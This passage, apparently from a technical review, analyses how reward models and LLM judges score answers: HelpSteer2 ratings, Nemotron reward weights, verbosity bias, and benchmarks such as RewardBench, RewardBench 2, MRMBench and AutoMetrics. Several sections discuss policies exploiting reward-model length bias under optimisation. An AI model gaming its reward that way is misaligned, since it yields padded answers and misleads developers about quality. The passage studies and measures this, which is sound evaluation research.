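| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |
| Length in characters | 0.195 | 0.085 |

The squared correlation between two ratings is the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for. For verbosity and helpfulness, this share fell from 6.5% in HelpSteer to 0.4% in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 team attributes the fall to annotators being less influenced by wordiness, and expects reward models trained on the data to learn that long answers are not much more helpful.

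Other changes between the datasets could have had the same effect. HelpSteer's answers were short, with an average verbosity of 1.53, so extra words may often have added something missing. HelpSteer2's answers were three times as long, with an average verbosity of 2.00, so they had less to gain from more words. The team also generated some HelpSteer2 answers by giving SteerLM randomly chosen attribute scores, to vary their style. Any answers with a randomly chosen verbosity would weaken the link between verbosity and quality, regardless of what annotators thought of wordy answers.

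Verbosity can also affect helpfulness even when the correlation between them is near zero. If average helpfulness were 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2 at verbosity levels 0 to 4, with equally many answers at each level, the correlation would be zero, even though helpfulness would be two points higher at the middle level than at either extreme. Opposite preferences among raters can also cancel out. Because the figures pool answers to different prompts, they don't show whether raters favoured the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

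Because the correlation is low, a judge could not match these helpfulness ratings well by scoring length alone. A judge's scores may still correlate with length more strongly than the ratings do, as the reward model's scores did on WebGPT.

### Whether five ratings are five pieces of information

In HelpSteer2, correctness accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness. The two ratings overlap by definition, since an accurate and complete answer is usually helpful. The same person also gives both ratings in one sitting, so their overall impression of the answer can affect both.

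Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose because nearly all the newer answers were coherent, which left factual accuracy as the main difference between them. The answers also came from a much wider range of models, from 8 billion to 340 billion parameters, and helpfulness ratings varied more than before. Greater variation in quality tends to strengthen such correlations.

Coherence also adds little, because most answers in HelpSteer2 score at or near the top of the scale, with an average of 3.64 out of 4. A model could predict about 3.6 for every answer and have a small squared error without learning to recognise incoherence.

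In the HelpSteer paper's regression, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, since its correlation with helpfulness is 0.853, so the other three attributes add only about 0.3 percentage points. Each attribute's contribution is statistically significant, which appears to support having several attributes, but with 37,000 answers even a very small contribution can be significant.

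Verbosity and complexity are nearly unrelated to helpfulness in HelpSteer2, so they describe something that the helpfulness rating leaves out, but they don't help much to predict which answer people will find more helpful. Consistent with this, when Wang and colleagues used only the helpfulness score of their 340-billion-parameter reward model instead of a weighted sum of all five scores, its accuracy on RewardBench fell by just 1.0%.

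The best evidence for five separate attributes comes from training policies, not from judging. The HelpSteer team trained SteerLM policies with one attribute left out at a time and tested them on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10. Leaving out one attribute lowered the score from 7.54, the result with all five, to between 6.92 and 7.17, with the largest drop for correctness. Removing helpfulness improved the score on a separate test of truthfulness from 0.561 to 0.575, which suggests that the helpfulness and correctness ratings were not interchangeable, at least in the first dataset. However, the team evaluated each policy only once, and GPT-4 may have its own length preferences. Leaving out verbosity shortened the answers by 14%, so it's hard to tell how much of that policy's lower score reflects worse answers.

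In practice, HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness ratings largely share one strong measure of quality. Its coherence ratings measure coherence only weakly, and its complexity and verbosity ratings describe style.

### Whose judgments the ratings record

All the raters for both datasets lived in the United States, and nearly all the text is in English. Wang and colleagues caution that ideas of helpfulness may differ between cultures, and that treating HelpSteer's ratings as valid outside the US would be risky. Verbosity ratings could easily differ too, because the guidelines define verbosity by what a user expects.

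The HelpSteer2 prompts come mainly from ShareGPT, a site where people published their ChatGPT conversations. To avoid over-representing popular subjects, the team grouped the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them. About a third of the final prompts are general or scientific, and about a quarter ask for long texts such as stories, dialogues or documents.

The data contains little code. The raters were not programmers, so the team filtered out prompts containing snippets of common programming languages and told raters to skip tasks that required writing or understanding non-trivial code. About 11% of the prompts still concern programming, but they don't require code in the answer. A judge trained on these ratings therefore has to rely on its other training to score a program, including how long a good program should be.

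Some combinations of ratings are also rare, and Wang and colleagues warn that a model may do worse on them. This matters for length bias because a model needs enough short correct answers and long wrong ones to learn that length and correctness are separate. The overall correlations do not show how many of each the dataset contains.

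## Nemotron-4-340B-Reward: five scores and how they become one verdict

Nvidia trained Nemotron-4-340B-Reward on the HelpSteer2 ratings and released it in June 2024. The model scores each answer on each of the five attributes. Picking the better of two answers requires combining these scores into a single number, so someone has to decide how much each attribute counts and whether verbosity counts for or against an answer. Nvidia has published more than one formula for this.

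### The model and its smaller sibling

Wang and colleagues built the reward model from Nemotron-4-340B-Base, a language model with 340 billion parameters. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), each of its hidden states has 18,432 numbers, so the linear layer that produces the five scores has only about 92,000 weights. They trained the model for two passes through HelpSteer2 with the squared-error loss. They trained a smaller reward model, Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM, in the same way from Meta's Llama 3 70B.

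Nvidia's model card for the larger model limits the conversation and answer together to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. That was ample for HelpSteer2, where the average answer is about 1,500 characters long, but it is far too little for newer models that reason at length before answering. Nvidia trained one of these, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), with outputs of up to 49,000 tokens.

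The reward model returns nine numbers for each answer. The first four are left over from an earlier model's format and mean nothing. The other five are the attribute scores, which typically fall between 0 and 4.

### Scores on a common scale

Wang and colleagues used regression partly because predicted ratings can be compared across prompts, whereas Bradley–Terry scores can't. This difference matters when a developer filters answers with a fixed cut-off.

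Suppose two good answers to one question deserve ratings of 3.5 and 2.5, and two poor answers to another question deserve 1.5 and 0.5. A Bradley–Terry model could score the good answers 1 and 0 and the poor ones 8 and 7 without increasing its loss. A developer who kept only answers scoring above 5 would then keep both poor ones and discard both good ones. The squared-error loss discourages such scores, because a score of 8 for an answer rated 1.5 would add 42.25 to the loss.

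In practice, Bradley–Terry scores can fall far outside any rating scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that its best Bradley–Terry model scored the answers in RewardBench between −33.50 and 2.65. Regression scores usually stay within the range of the ratings and keep their meaning, so a 3 for helpfulness still means "mostly helpful". But the common scale depends on the annotators, so if they rate answers to hard questions more leniently, the model will too.

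The Nemotron-4 report also credits regression with capturing small differences in quality between similar answers. The evidence for this is weaker. When Wang and colleagues compared the two types of model on RewardBench, the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch came within 0.3 percentage points of the best regression model. They concluded that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them, including how strongly annotators preferred an answer.

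### The weights, and the sign on verbosity

A combined score is a weighted sum of the attribute scores. The HelpSteer2 paper gives one set of weights, which the team used with the 70B model. The model card for *Llama3 70B SteerLM RM* recommends another set for the same model, and the 340B model has its own.

| Attribute | HelpSteer2 paper (70B) | 70B model card | 340B model card |
|---|---|---|---|
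| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | not used | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | not used | −0.40 | −0.33 |

Both model cards give verbosity a negative weight, so wordiness lowers the combined score. The paper's formula omits verbosity. Two people who use the same 70B model can therefore rank the same answers differently, depending on which document they follow.

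Wang and colleagues say they chose the paper's weights because these best separated better answers from worse ones on RewardBench prompts. They also tested accuracy on RewardBench, so any accuracy they measured with those weights is probably a little too high.

The verbosity penalty is fairly small. With the 340B weights, raising the verbosity rating from lowest to highest lowers the combined score by 1.32 points, about as much as a 1.8-point drop in correctness. But few answers differ that much in verbosity. In HelpSteer2, a change of one standard deviation in the verbosity rating would move the combined score by 0.25, the smallest effect of the five attributes, compared with 0.94 for correctness.

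Complexity, which the 70B card describes as the intellectual depth needed to write the answer, has a positive weight that is larger than the penalty on verbosity. If a longer answer is also more technical, the bonus for complexity can cancel part or all of that penalty.

### How the penalty changes a ranking

Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale and gets two answers, one of 60 words and one of 250. The attribute scores below are invented, and the last two rows combine them using the two formulas for the 70B model.

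| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Correctness | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Coherence | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Complexity | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Verbosity | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Combined score, paper | 6.51 | 6.80 |
| Combined score, model card | 6.94 | 6.70 |

Under the paper's formula, the long answer wins by 0.29 because its helpfulness and correctness scores are slightly higher. The 70B model card's formula adds 0.28 to that lead for complexity but subtracts 0.80 for verbosity, so the short answer wins by about 0.24. The short answer also wins under the 340B weights. If the long answer's complexity score were slightly higher, at 2.5, it would reach 6.98 on the 70B card's formula and win again.

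Which ranking is right depends on why the long answer scored higher for helpfulness and correctness. The penalty corrects for annotators who rated the training data and were simply impressed by length, but it overcorrects if the long answer explains something the short one leaves out. It may also count the extra words twice, because helpfulness is meant to be an overall rating and annotators who disliked those words may have already lowered it.

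A negative weight on verbosity does not guarantee that longer answers score lower. Suppose an extra paragraph raises predicted helpfulness and correctness by 0.2 each, complexity by 0.1 and verbosity by 0.5. With the 340B weights, the first three changes add 0.255 to the combined score and the verbosity change subtracts 0.165, so the score rises by 0.09. Determining whether the whole formula favours length requires measuring how all five scores change as an answer gets longer.

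A fixed penalty also treats the lowest possible verbosity as ideal, other things being equal. For SteerLM, a method in which a policy writes answers to match requested attribute scores, Wang and colleagues instead requested a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and a 2 for complexity and verbosity. They had requested a 4 for everything with the original HelpSteer data, but lowered complexity and verbosity for HelpSteer2 because its answers are about three times as long and more complex.

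An updated version, SteerLM 2.0, trains the policy towards answers whose predicted scores fit the request. It converts each prediction into probabilities for the possible ratings, with a spread of about 0.4 points in the middle of the scale. If the request is for a verbosity of 2, answers with predicted verbosities of 0.5 and 3.5 are both poor matches. SteerLM 2.0 can therefore penalise an answer for being too terse, which a single negative weight on verbosity cannot do.

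### Does predicting verbosity separate it from quality?

The Nemotron-4 report states that multi-attribute regression models are better at separating real helpfulness from irrelevant features, such as needless length. But a model also lowers its squared-error loss by reproducing any preference for length in the helpfulness ratings.

Suppose padding an answer leaves its quality unchanged but raises its average helpfulness rating from 3.0 to 3.3 and its verbosity rating from 2 to 3. A perfectly trained model would predict 3.3 and 3. If it ignored the padding and predicted 3.0 for helpfulness, its squared error would rise by 0.09, however accurate its verbosity score was. Better training therefore makes the model reproduce the annotators' preference for longer answers more closely.

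The verbosity ratings could still help an imperfectly trained model. They can affect the helpfulness score only through the hidden state, which all five outputs share. Learning to predict verbosity might give the model a clearer internal measure of wordiness, relative to what the prompt asked for. The helpfulness output could then learn to ignore that measure or to use it as a shortcut, as the 2023 reward models used length when they couldn't judge quality. Only the helpfulness ratings make the loss favour one outcome over the other.

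*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to testing this. Its model trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher on RewardBench than the one trained on all five attributes. The five-attribute model did better only on Chat-Hard, where the judge has to tell a good answer from a great one (85.5% against 84.2%). This is weak evidence either way, because RewardBench doesn't isolate length. RM-Bench is a more direct test because it pairs short correct answers with long wrong ones.

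A separate verbosity score makes it possible to measure how annotators' helpfulness ratings vary with verbosity. In HelpSteer2, the correlation and standard deviations imply that each extra point of verbosity goes with about 0.10 more points of helpfulness. Subtracting 0.10 points of helpfulness for each point of verbosity would remove the linear correlation between the two ratings. But the ratings can't show how much of the 0.10 is bias and how much reflects useful detail. The model's own scores may also follow verbosity more closely than the ratings do, which would make the correction too small.

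### How Nvidia used the scores

Nvidia's main use for the 340B model was to prepare training data for Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, its chat model. Language models generated more than 98% of the data for the chat model's fine-tuning, so an automatic judge had a lot of influence over what it learned. The work had two main parts:

- **Filtering dialogues.** A language model played both user and assistant in conversations of three turns. The reward model scored each conversation, and Nvidia discarded those below a fixed threshold.
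- **Ranking answers.** Several models answered the same prompt, and the reward model's scores decided which answer became the chosen one and which the rejected one.

Nvidia first used an ordinary language model to rank responses. The model judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and Nvidia kept the pair only if both verdicts agreed. Nvidia later switched to the reward model, which was more accurate on Chat-Hard (87% against 54%). Where possible, as with maths problems, Nvidia instead checked answers with a program or against a known solution, so any length bias in the reward model mattered most for questions without a checkable answer.

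Nvidia used the size of the gap between two scores as well as their order. Direct preference optimization uses only the order, so it pushes the policy away from a rejected answer that was almost as good just as it does from a terrible one. Nvidia followed it with reward-aware preference optimization, which trains the policy to match the gap between the reward model's scores. When two answers are close, a small scoring error then has only a small effect, whereas under direct preference optimization it can reverse which answer the policy is trained to prefer.

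Nvidia also used helpfulness scores from Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to compare two sets of prompts, one synthetic and one from real users. It had Mixtral, an open language model, answer both sets. The answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher on average, and Nvidia concluded that the real prompts were harder. This comparison requires scores that mean the same thing on different prompts, so a Bradley–Terry model could not have supported it. Even with a regression model, part of the difference could come from length or style if the two sets call for different kinds of answer.

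Results with the 70B model suggest that training a policy on these scores need not lengthen its answers. Wang and colleagues used the paper's formula, with no penalty for verbosity, to label the best and worst of ten answers to each prompt. Further training on those pairs shortened the average answer from 1,532 to 1,492 characters. Reinforcement learning with PPO and the same formula shortened it from 1,514 to 1,497.

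So the growth seen in the 2023 experiments did not recur, even without a penalty. One possible reason is that the HelpSteer2 ratings barely reward length. Another is that the policy changed too little to have much chance of exploiting a bias, since the PPO run lasted at most 64 steps and, by the team's account, made only small improvements in style.

### Combining regression with Bradley–Terry training

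Four months after HelpSteer2, the same group's best reward model no longer used the five scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* adds preferences to the existing ratings. Annotators chose the better of two answers and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The team coded these strengths as 1, 2 and 3.

The standard Bradley–Terry loss ignores how strong each preference is. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by that strength, which is equivalent to showing the model a strong preference three times and a slight one once. If the chosen answer scores 1.0 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one. This scaled version raised accuracy on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%. An older variant, which sets a wider target gap between the scores when the preference is stronger, brought no improvement.

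The team then combined the two approaches in stages:

1. Train a regression model on the helpfulness ratings alone (93.0%).
2. Continue training it on the preferences with the scaled loss (93.7%).
3. Push the model's weights further in the direction in which they moved during the second stage (94.1%).

The gain from the second stage suggests that ratings and preferences contain different information. The team gave practical reasons for leaving out the other four attributes. With one output, the training goals can't conflict, and nobody has to choose weights for a combined score.

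Because of this simplicity, the model's scores lost their common scale. According to the model card for Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, the finished model, a higher score means a better answer only when both answers respond to the same prompt. Training started from a regression model, but the Bradley–Terry stage evidently moved the scores off the 0-to-4 scale. This approach produced the scores of −33.50 to 2.65.

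Policies trained with the new reward model also wrote longer answers. The starting policy averaged 1,729 characters per answer. PPO raised this to 1,843, and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, raised it to 2,200, an increase of 27%. Direct preference optimization, which used the preference pairs without the reward model, shortened answers to about 1,500 characters, possibly because the answers in the dataset average close to that length.

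Wang and colleagues argue that the extra text was meaningful, because the REINFORCE policy also did much better on a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that adjusts for length. One of their examples fits that view. Asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", the REINFORCE policy spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted three, while the other policies in the comparison and several well-known models of the time gave short answers with a count of two. But one example can't show how much of the 27% was useful, and the team warns that the benchmark's automatic judge may be too weak to assess such strong models.

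### Training one score and several scores together

A different combination keeps the attribute scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a paper later accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, attached two linear layers to the same language model. One layer returns a single score and learns from preference pairs. The other returns the attribute scores and learns from ratings. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

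total loss = Bradley–Terry loss on the pairs + squared error on the ratings

The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets, which is useful because preference pairs are plentiful but careful ratings of several attributes are scarce. Both losses shape the same hidden state, so each layer can benefit from the other's data.

The attribute scores improved most. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 alone and then on HelpSteer2 together with 40,000 preference pairs. On RewardBench, the average of its attribute scores was higher for the better answer 66.0% of the time without the pairs and 79.9% with them. Much of the gain came from safety questions and easy chat questions, while accuracy on Chat-Hard rose only from 60.1% to 61.8%. In a smaller model, adding the ratings also raised the single score's accuracy from 64.2% to 71.0%.

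With learned weights instead of a plain average, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 89.0%, just ahead of Nvidia's 70B model at 88.8%. The paper's comparison table lists Nemotron-4-340B-Reward with an average of 93.7%, but its figures are shifted by one column, and the correct average is 92.0%.

The paper's argument about verbosity is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using several scores makes the reward model harder for a policy to exploit, since the policy can't raise the overall score by improving helpfulness while neglecting verbosity. That depends on how verbosity enters the overall score. Their basic method takes a plain average of the attribute scores, including verbosity, so being wordier raises the result. The short bread answer would average 2.58 and the long one 3.16, a wider margin than under the formula in Nvidia's paper, largely because the long answer is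 longer.

They also prove, under certain assumptions, that a high single score guarantees a minimum value for the average attribute score. If that average includes verbosity, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the answer is concise or even correct, because a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another.

The experiments on exploitation have a similar gap. The team trained policies with PPO and also selected the best of up to 405 answers, then checked the results with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment. With the joint model, the gold score kept rising as optimisation continued, while with several other reward models it stalled or fell. This is good evidence that the joint model agrees better with the gold model under optimisation. But the gold model was also trained on human preferences and may have its own length bias, so agreement with it doesn't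 show that the joint model is free of one.

### HelpSteer3 and the end of the fixed attributes

Nvidia's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), relied more on preferences. It contains 40,476 pairs of answers from 17 language models, covering general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared the pairs, choosing the better answer, indicating how much better it was, and explaining why in one or two sentences. These explanations replace the five ratings. Annotators could mention anything they noticed, including wordiness, but did not score it separately.

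Some of the instructions favour longer answers for good reason. Annotators of programming tasks had to consider whether the code contained enough comments, so a well-commented solution could score higher than a shorter one that worked equally well.

The training data also affected how strongly length influenced the judges. A model trained on the English subsets preferred the concise correct answer 24.8 percentage points less often when the wrong answer was verbose than when it was concise. For a model trained on the multilingual subset, the drop was only 6.4 points. Both models started from Llama 3.3 70B, used the scaled Bradley–Terry loss and had the same number of attributes, so the difference probably comes from what the annotators preferred and which answers they saw.

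The team also trained generative reward models on the same data. These models write an assessment of an answer before scoring it, instead of computing the score directly from a hidden state. They were more accurate but needed over 100 times as much computation per judgment. In May 2025 the team considered them much less practical for reinforcement learning.

By December Nvidia was using a generative reward model for that purpose. *Nemotron 3 Nano* explains the change by citing research in which such models handled unfamiliar answers better than Bradley–Terry models and were harder for a policy to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes how the judge compares two answers, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them.

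Nvidia's more recent reward models follow this pattern. According to its model card, the judge behind Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nvidia (2026) released in June, gives each answer a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score, and it can also apply principles that users supply. A smaller Nvidia model, Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle, scores how well an answer meets a single user-written principle. Neither description includes HelpSteer's five fixed attributes. Nvidia still offers the older Nemotron-4 models for download but seems to have stopped building judges that return those five scores.

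To get a verbosity score from the newer judges, a user can write a principle such as "the answer should be no longer than the question requires". This is more flexible than a fixed attribute, but the score depends on the principle's wording, and there may be no human verbosity ratings to check it against.

Nvidia now also deals with length outside the judge. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a training procedure that adjusts the judge's scores for length and adds a conciseness bonus that depends on answer quality. The stated purpose is to keep the number of generated tokens from growing rapidly without making the answers worse. This saves computation whether or not the judge favours long answers, so it is weak evidence about the judge's own bias.

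## How closely the judges agree with human ratings

Nvidia used RewardBench to compare its datasets and training losses, and to choose the weights in one of its formulas. A high RewardBench score means that a judge usually scores the better of two answers higher. It does not show that the judge's verbosity scores match the ratings people would give, or that the judge would rank ten chatbots in the order people would. Several large benchmarks test whether judges pick the better answer, but there is much less evidence on whether they agree with people about attribute scores or rankings of whole systems.

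### RewardBench and its leaders in 2024

RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, divides its tasks into ordinary chat, harder chat (Chat-Hard), safety and reasoning. The overall score is the unweighted average of the accuracies in these four categories, and random guessing would score 50%.

Wang and colleagues compared their models with others on the benchmark's public leaderboard in June 2024. Their comparison includes ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts nineteen attribute scores and combines them into one.

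| Judge | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall | Prior sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 92.0 | 67.4 |
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3 70B trained on HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024), prompted to judge | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3 70B trained on HelpSteer | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 66.1 | 67.7 |

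Multi-attribute models ranked first and second, ahead of GPT-4. The model trained on the original HelpSteer did well on ordinary chat but scored little better than chance on safety and reasoning, so its overall score of 66.1% is a poor guide to its performance in any of the four categories.

The last column is an optional fifth category made up of older preference datasets, called the prior sets. Wang and colleagues left it out of the average, which affects the order at the top. If the prior sets counted as much as the other categories, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward would average 87.1% and ArmoRM 87.5%. Published RewardBench averages are therefore comparable only if they give the prior sets the same weight.

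The prior sets also barely separate good judges from bad ones. The model trained on HelpSteer trails Nemotron-4-340B-Reward by 26 points overall but scores slightly higher on the prior sets. No judge in the comparison scored above 78.2% on them, perhaps partly because the labels are noisy. If 20% of the labels went against what most people would choose, a judge that always sided with the majority would score only 80%.

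### RewardBench 2

By 2025 the best models had little room left to improve on RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so developers could not have tuned their models to them. In five of the six domains, the judge has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

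| Domain | Prompts | What the judge has to recognise | How the team decided which answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | An answer that obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked the rule |
| Maths | 183 | A correct solution | Majority vote, then a check by hand |
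| Safety | 450 | A suitable decision to help or refuse | Rubrics, then a check by hand |
| Focus | 495 | An answer to the question actually asked | The wrong answers came from altered prompts |
| Ties | 102 | Every correct answer, where there are several | A check by hand |

The Ties domain contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge does well if it scores all the correct colours above all the wrong answers, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct colours.

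Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark. The new format could account for much of that. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs would rank the right answer above three wrong ones only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if its errors were independent. Real errors overlap, so the format alone should lower scores by somewhat less than 17 points, and harder questions probably explain the rest. Tuning to the original benchmark may also have contributed. Results on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained. They see this as a possible sign that developers had optimised for the original.

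These are some of the leading judges in the paper, with their overall scores and four of the six domains:

| Judge | Type | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Single score | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 2.5 72B | Scores written criteria | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General language model | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
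| QRM, Gemma 2 27B | Multi-attribute | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | General language model | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | Single score | 75.8 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 93.2 |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | Multi-attribute | 73.9 | 68.8 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 97.6 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | Single score | 73.1 | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 96.2 |

Multi-attribute models no longer led. QRM and URM, which learned to predict attribute ratings, were each less than one point ahead of the older Skywork model built on the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The newer Skywork model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, outputs only a single score and beat URM by 10 points. Whatever produced that improvement mattered far more than the number of scores.

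General language models were competitive without any training as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the best at maths but weak at spotting answers that strayed from the question. The team tried two ways of prompting these models, picking the best of four answers or rating each one separately, and reported the better result, which slightly inflates their scores. But the Gemini and Claude models in the table date from 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the table probably understates how well a general language model can judge today.

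Of the judges here, LMUnit comes closest to using a rubric, because it scores an answer against criteria written in ordinary language. It had the highest factuality score in the table, but its weakest domain was precise instructions, even though they might seem to suit such a judge.

Few labels in RewardBench 2 record what people prefer. Malik and colleagues chose skills with right and wrong answers because preferences are subjective. A judge could therefore score well on the benchmark and still disagree with people about which of two correct answers is better, a choice that often depends on length and style.

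### Matching the rating on each attribute

A benchmark of pairs can't show whether a judge recognises wordiness or complexity. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, designed MRMBench for this purpose. It covers harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes, and it works as follows:

1. Give the reward model a prompt and an answer that people have rated, and record the hidden state from which it would normally compute its score.
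2. Leave the reward model unchanged and train a new linear classifier to predict the human label from that hidden state, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 rated answers per attribute.
3. Count how often the classifier is right on about 1,000 further answers.

If the classifier does well, the hidden state contains information about that attribute. The easy version has two labels per attribute. For verbosity, ratings of 0 to 2 count as succinct and ratings of 3 and 4 as verbose. The hard version has three labels, and for verbosity, a rating of 2 gets the middle label.

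The table gives accuracies for three of the models. URM had the highest average on both versions. RM-Gemma-2B is a small reward model with a single score.

| Attribute | RM-Gemma-2B, easy | ArmoRM, easy | URM, easy | ArmoRM, hard | URM, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 83.2 | 87.5 | 81.4 | 82.9 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 67.5 | 74.7 | 67.7 | 75.0 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 69.8 | 75.6 | 44.9 | 52.1 |
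| Coherence | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 | 69.0 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 90.9 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 58.4 | 60.5 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 79.3 | 82.2 | 62.9 | 70.1 |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively but that none does well on every attribute. Correctness is the weakest attribute on the hard version, with accuracies from 27.2% to 52.3% across all the models. Recognising a small error requires factual knowledge that isn't needed to recognise wordiness.

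The accuracies on the easy version overstate how well the models judge answers. Many unrelated models score exactly 82.2% for verbosity and 90.9% for complexity. RM-Gemma-2B and a 3-billion-parameter model built on a different language model score within 0.2 points of each other on all six attributes. Their classifiers probably gave nearly every answer the more common label. In the training data, 75% of answers count as succinct and 87% as basic, so a classifier that ignores the answer can appear accurate. Compared with a baseline that always gives the more common label, URM is 33 points more accurate on harmlessness, 3 on helpfulness and 1 on correctness, and no more accurate on the other three attributes. ArmoRM is less accurate than the baseline on every attribute except harmlessness.

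The hard version is more informative about verbosity. URM scores highest, at 70.1%, while the weak models that seem to be guessing score about 62%. But URM had an advantage because its developers trained it on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. Huo and colleagues name HelpSteer as the source of their ratings, but their test sets of 1,038 answers are the same size as HelpSteer2's held-out portion, so the test may use the same kind of rating that URM learned to predict.

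MRMBench also doesn't test the attribute scores, because it replaces the layer that computes them. On the hard version, ArmoRM, which has nineteen scores, gets the same six accuracies as FsfairX, a reward model with a single score. ArmoRM's developers built it from FsfairX and trained only the layers on top, so both models have the same hidden states, and MRMBench uses nothing else from either model.

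A direct test would correlate a model's verbosity scores with human verbosity ratings that were not in its training data. Wang and colleagues could have run this test on the 5% of HelpSteer2 that they held out. They used the prediction error on that data to select the best version of each reward model, but then evaluated the selected models on RewardBench.

### Prompted judges and the HelpSteer2 ratings

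In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with HelpSteer2's ratings on every attribute, although most of the judges were prompted language models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that the judge and the human ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.34 would mean that they agree on 67% of pairs.

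The open language model Qwen3-32B helped create several kinds of judge for each attribute. In one, it wrote a short Python program to score the answers. In another, it wrote a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5 and then applied it. In a third, it received example answers with their human ratings.

| Attribute (HelpSteer2) | Python program | Rubric | Rated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.068 | 0.183 | 0.293 |
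| Correctness | 0.052 | 0.212 | 0.332 |
| Coherence | 0.024 | 0.138 | 0.192 |
| Complexity | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.335 |
| Verbosity | 0.224 | 0.234 | 0.432 |

The programs were almost useless for judging helpfulness and correctness, but they matched the verbosity ratings about as well as the rubric judge did. A short program can't understand an answer, so it was presumably measuring length or something close to it. Verbosity is supposed to be relative to the prompt, but simple counting seems to capture much of what the rubric judge got right about it.

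Rated examples nearly doubled the agreement with human ratings on verbosity and more than tripled it on complexity. The middle of these scales is a convention, so a language model can't work out from a description alone how many words HelpSteer2's annotators considered average for a recipe or a cover letter, but it can learn this from examples. A user who writes a conciseness principle for one of Nvidia's newer judges is likely to have the same difficulty.

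The full AutoMetrics method generates candidate judges, adds existing metrics from a library, selects the most relevant, and uses regression to combine the best five, weighting them by how well they predict human ratings. About 80 rated examples are enough. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, the combination scored 0.342 with Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.334 for the same model prompted with the annotators' instructions and 0.327 for the best single metric in the library. These differences are about the size of the uncertainty. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, the improvement over the prompted judge was clearer, from 0.259 to 0.324.

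In one HelpSteer2 run, the method selected two of the library's three trained reward models and three prompted judges, and gave all five similar weights, so each kind seems to contribute something the other lacks. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the reward models, because it pools answers to different prompts, and Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts.

### How noise limits agreement

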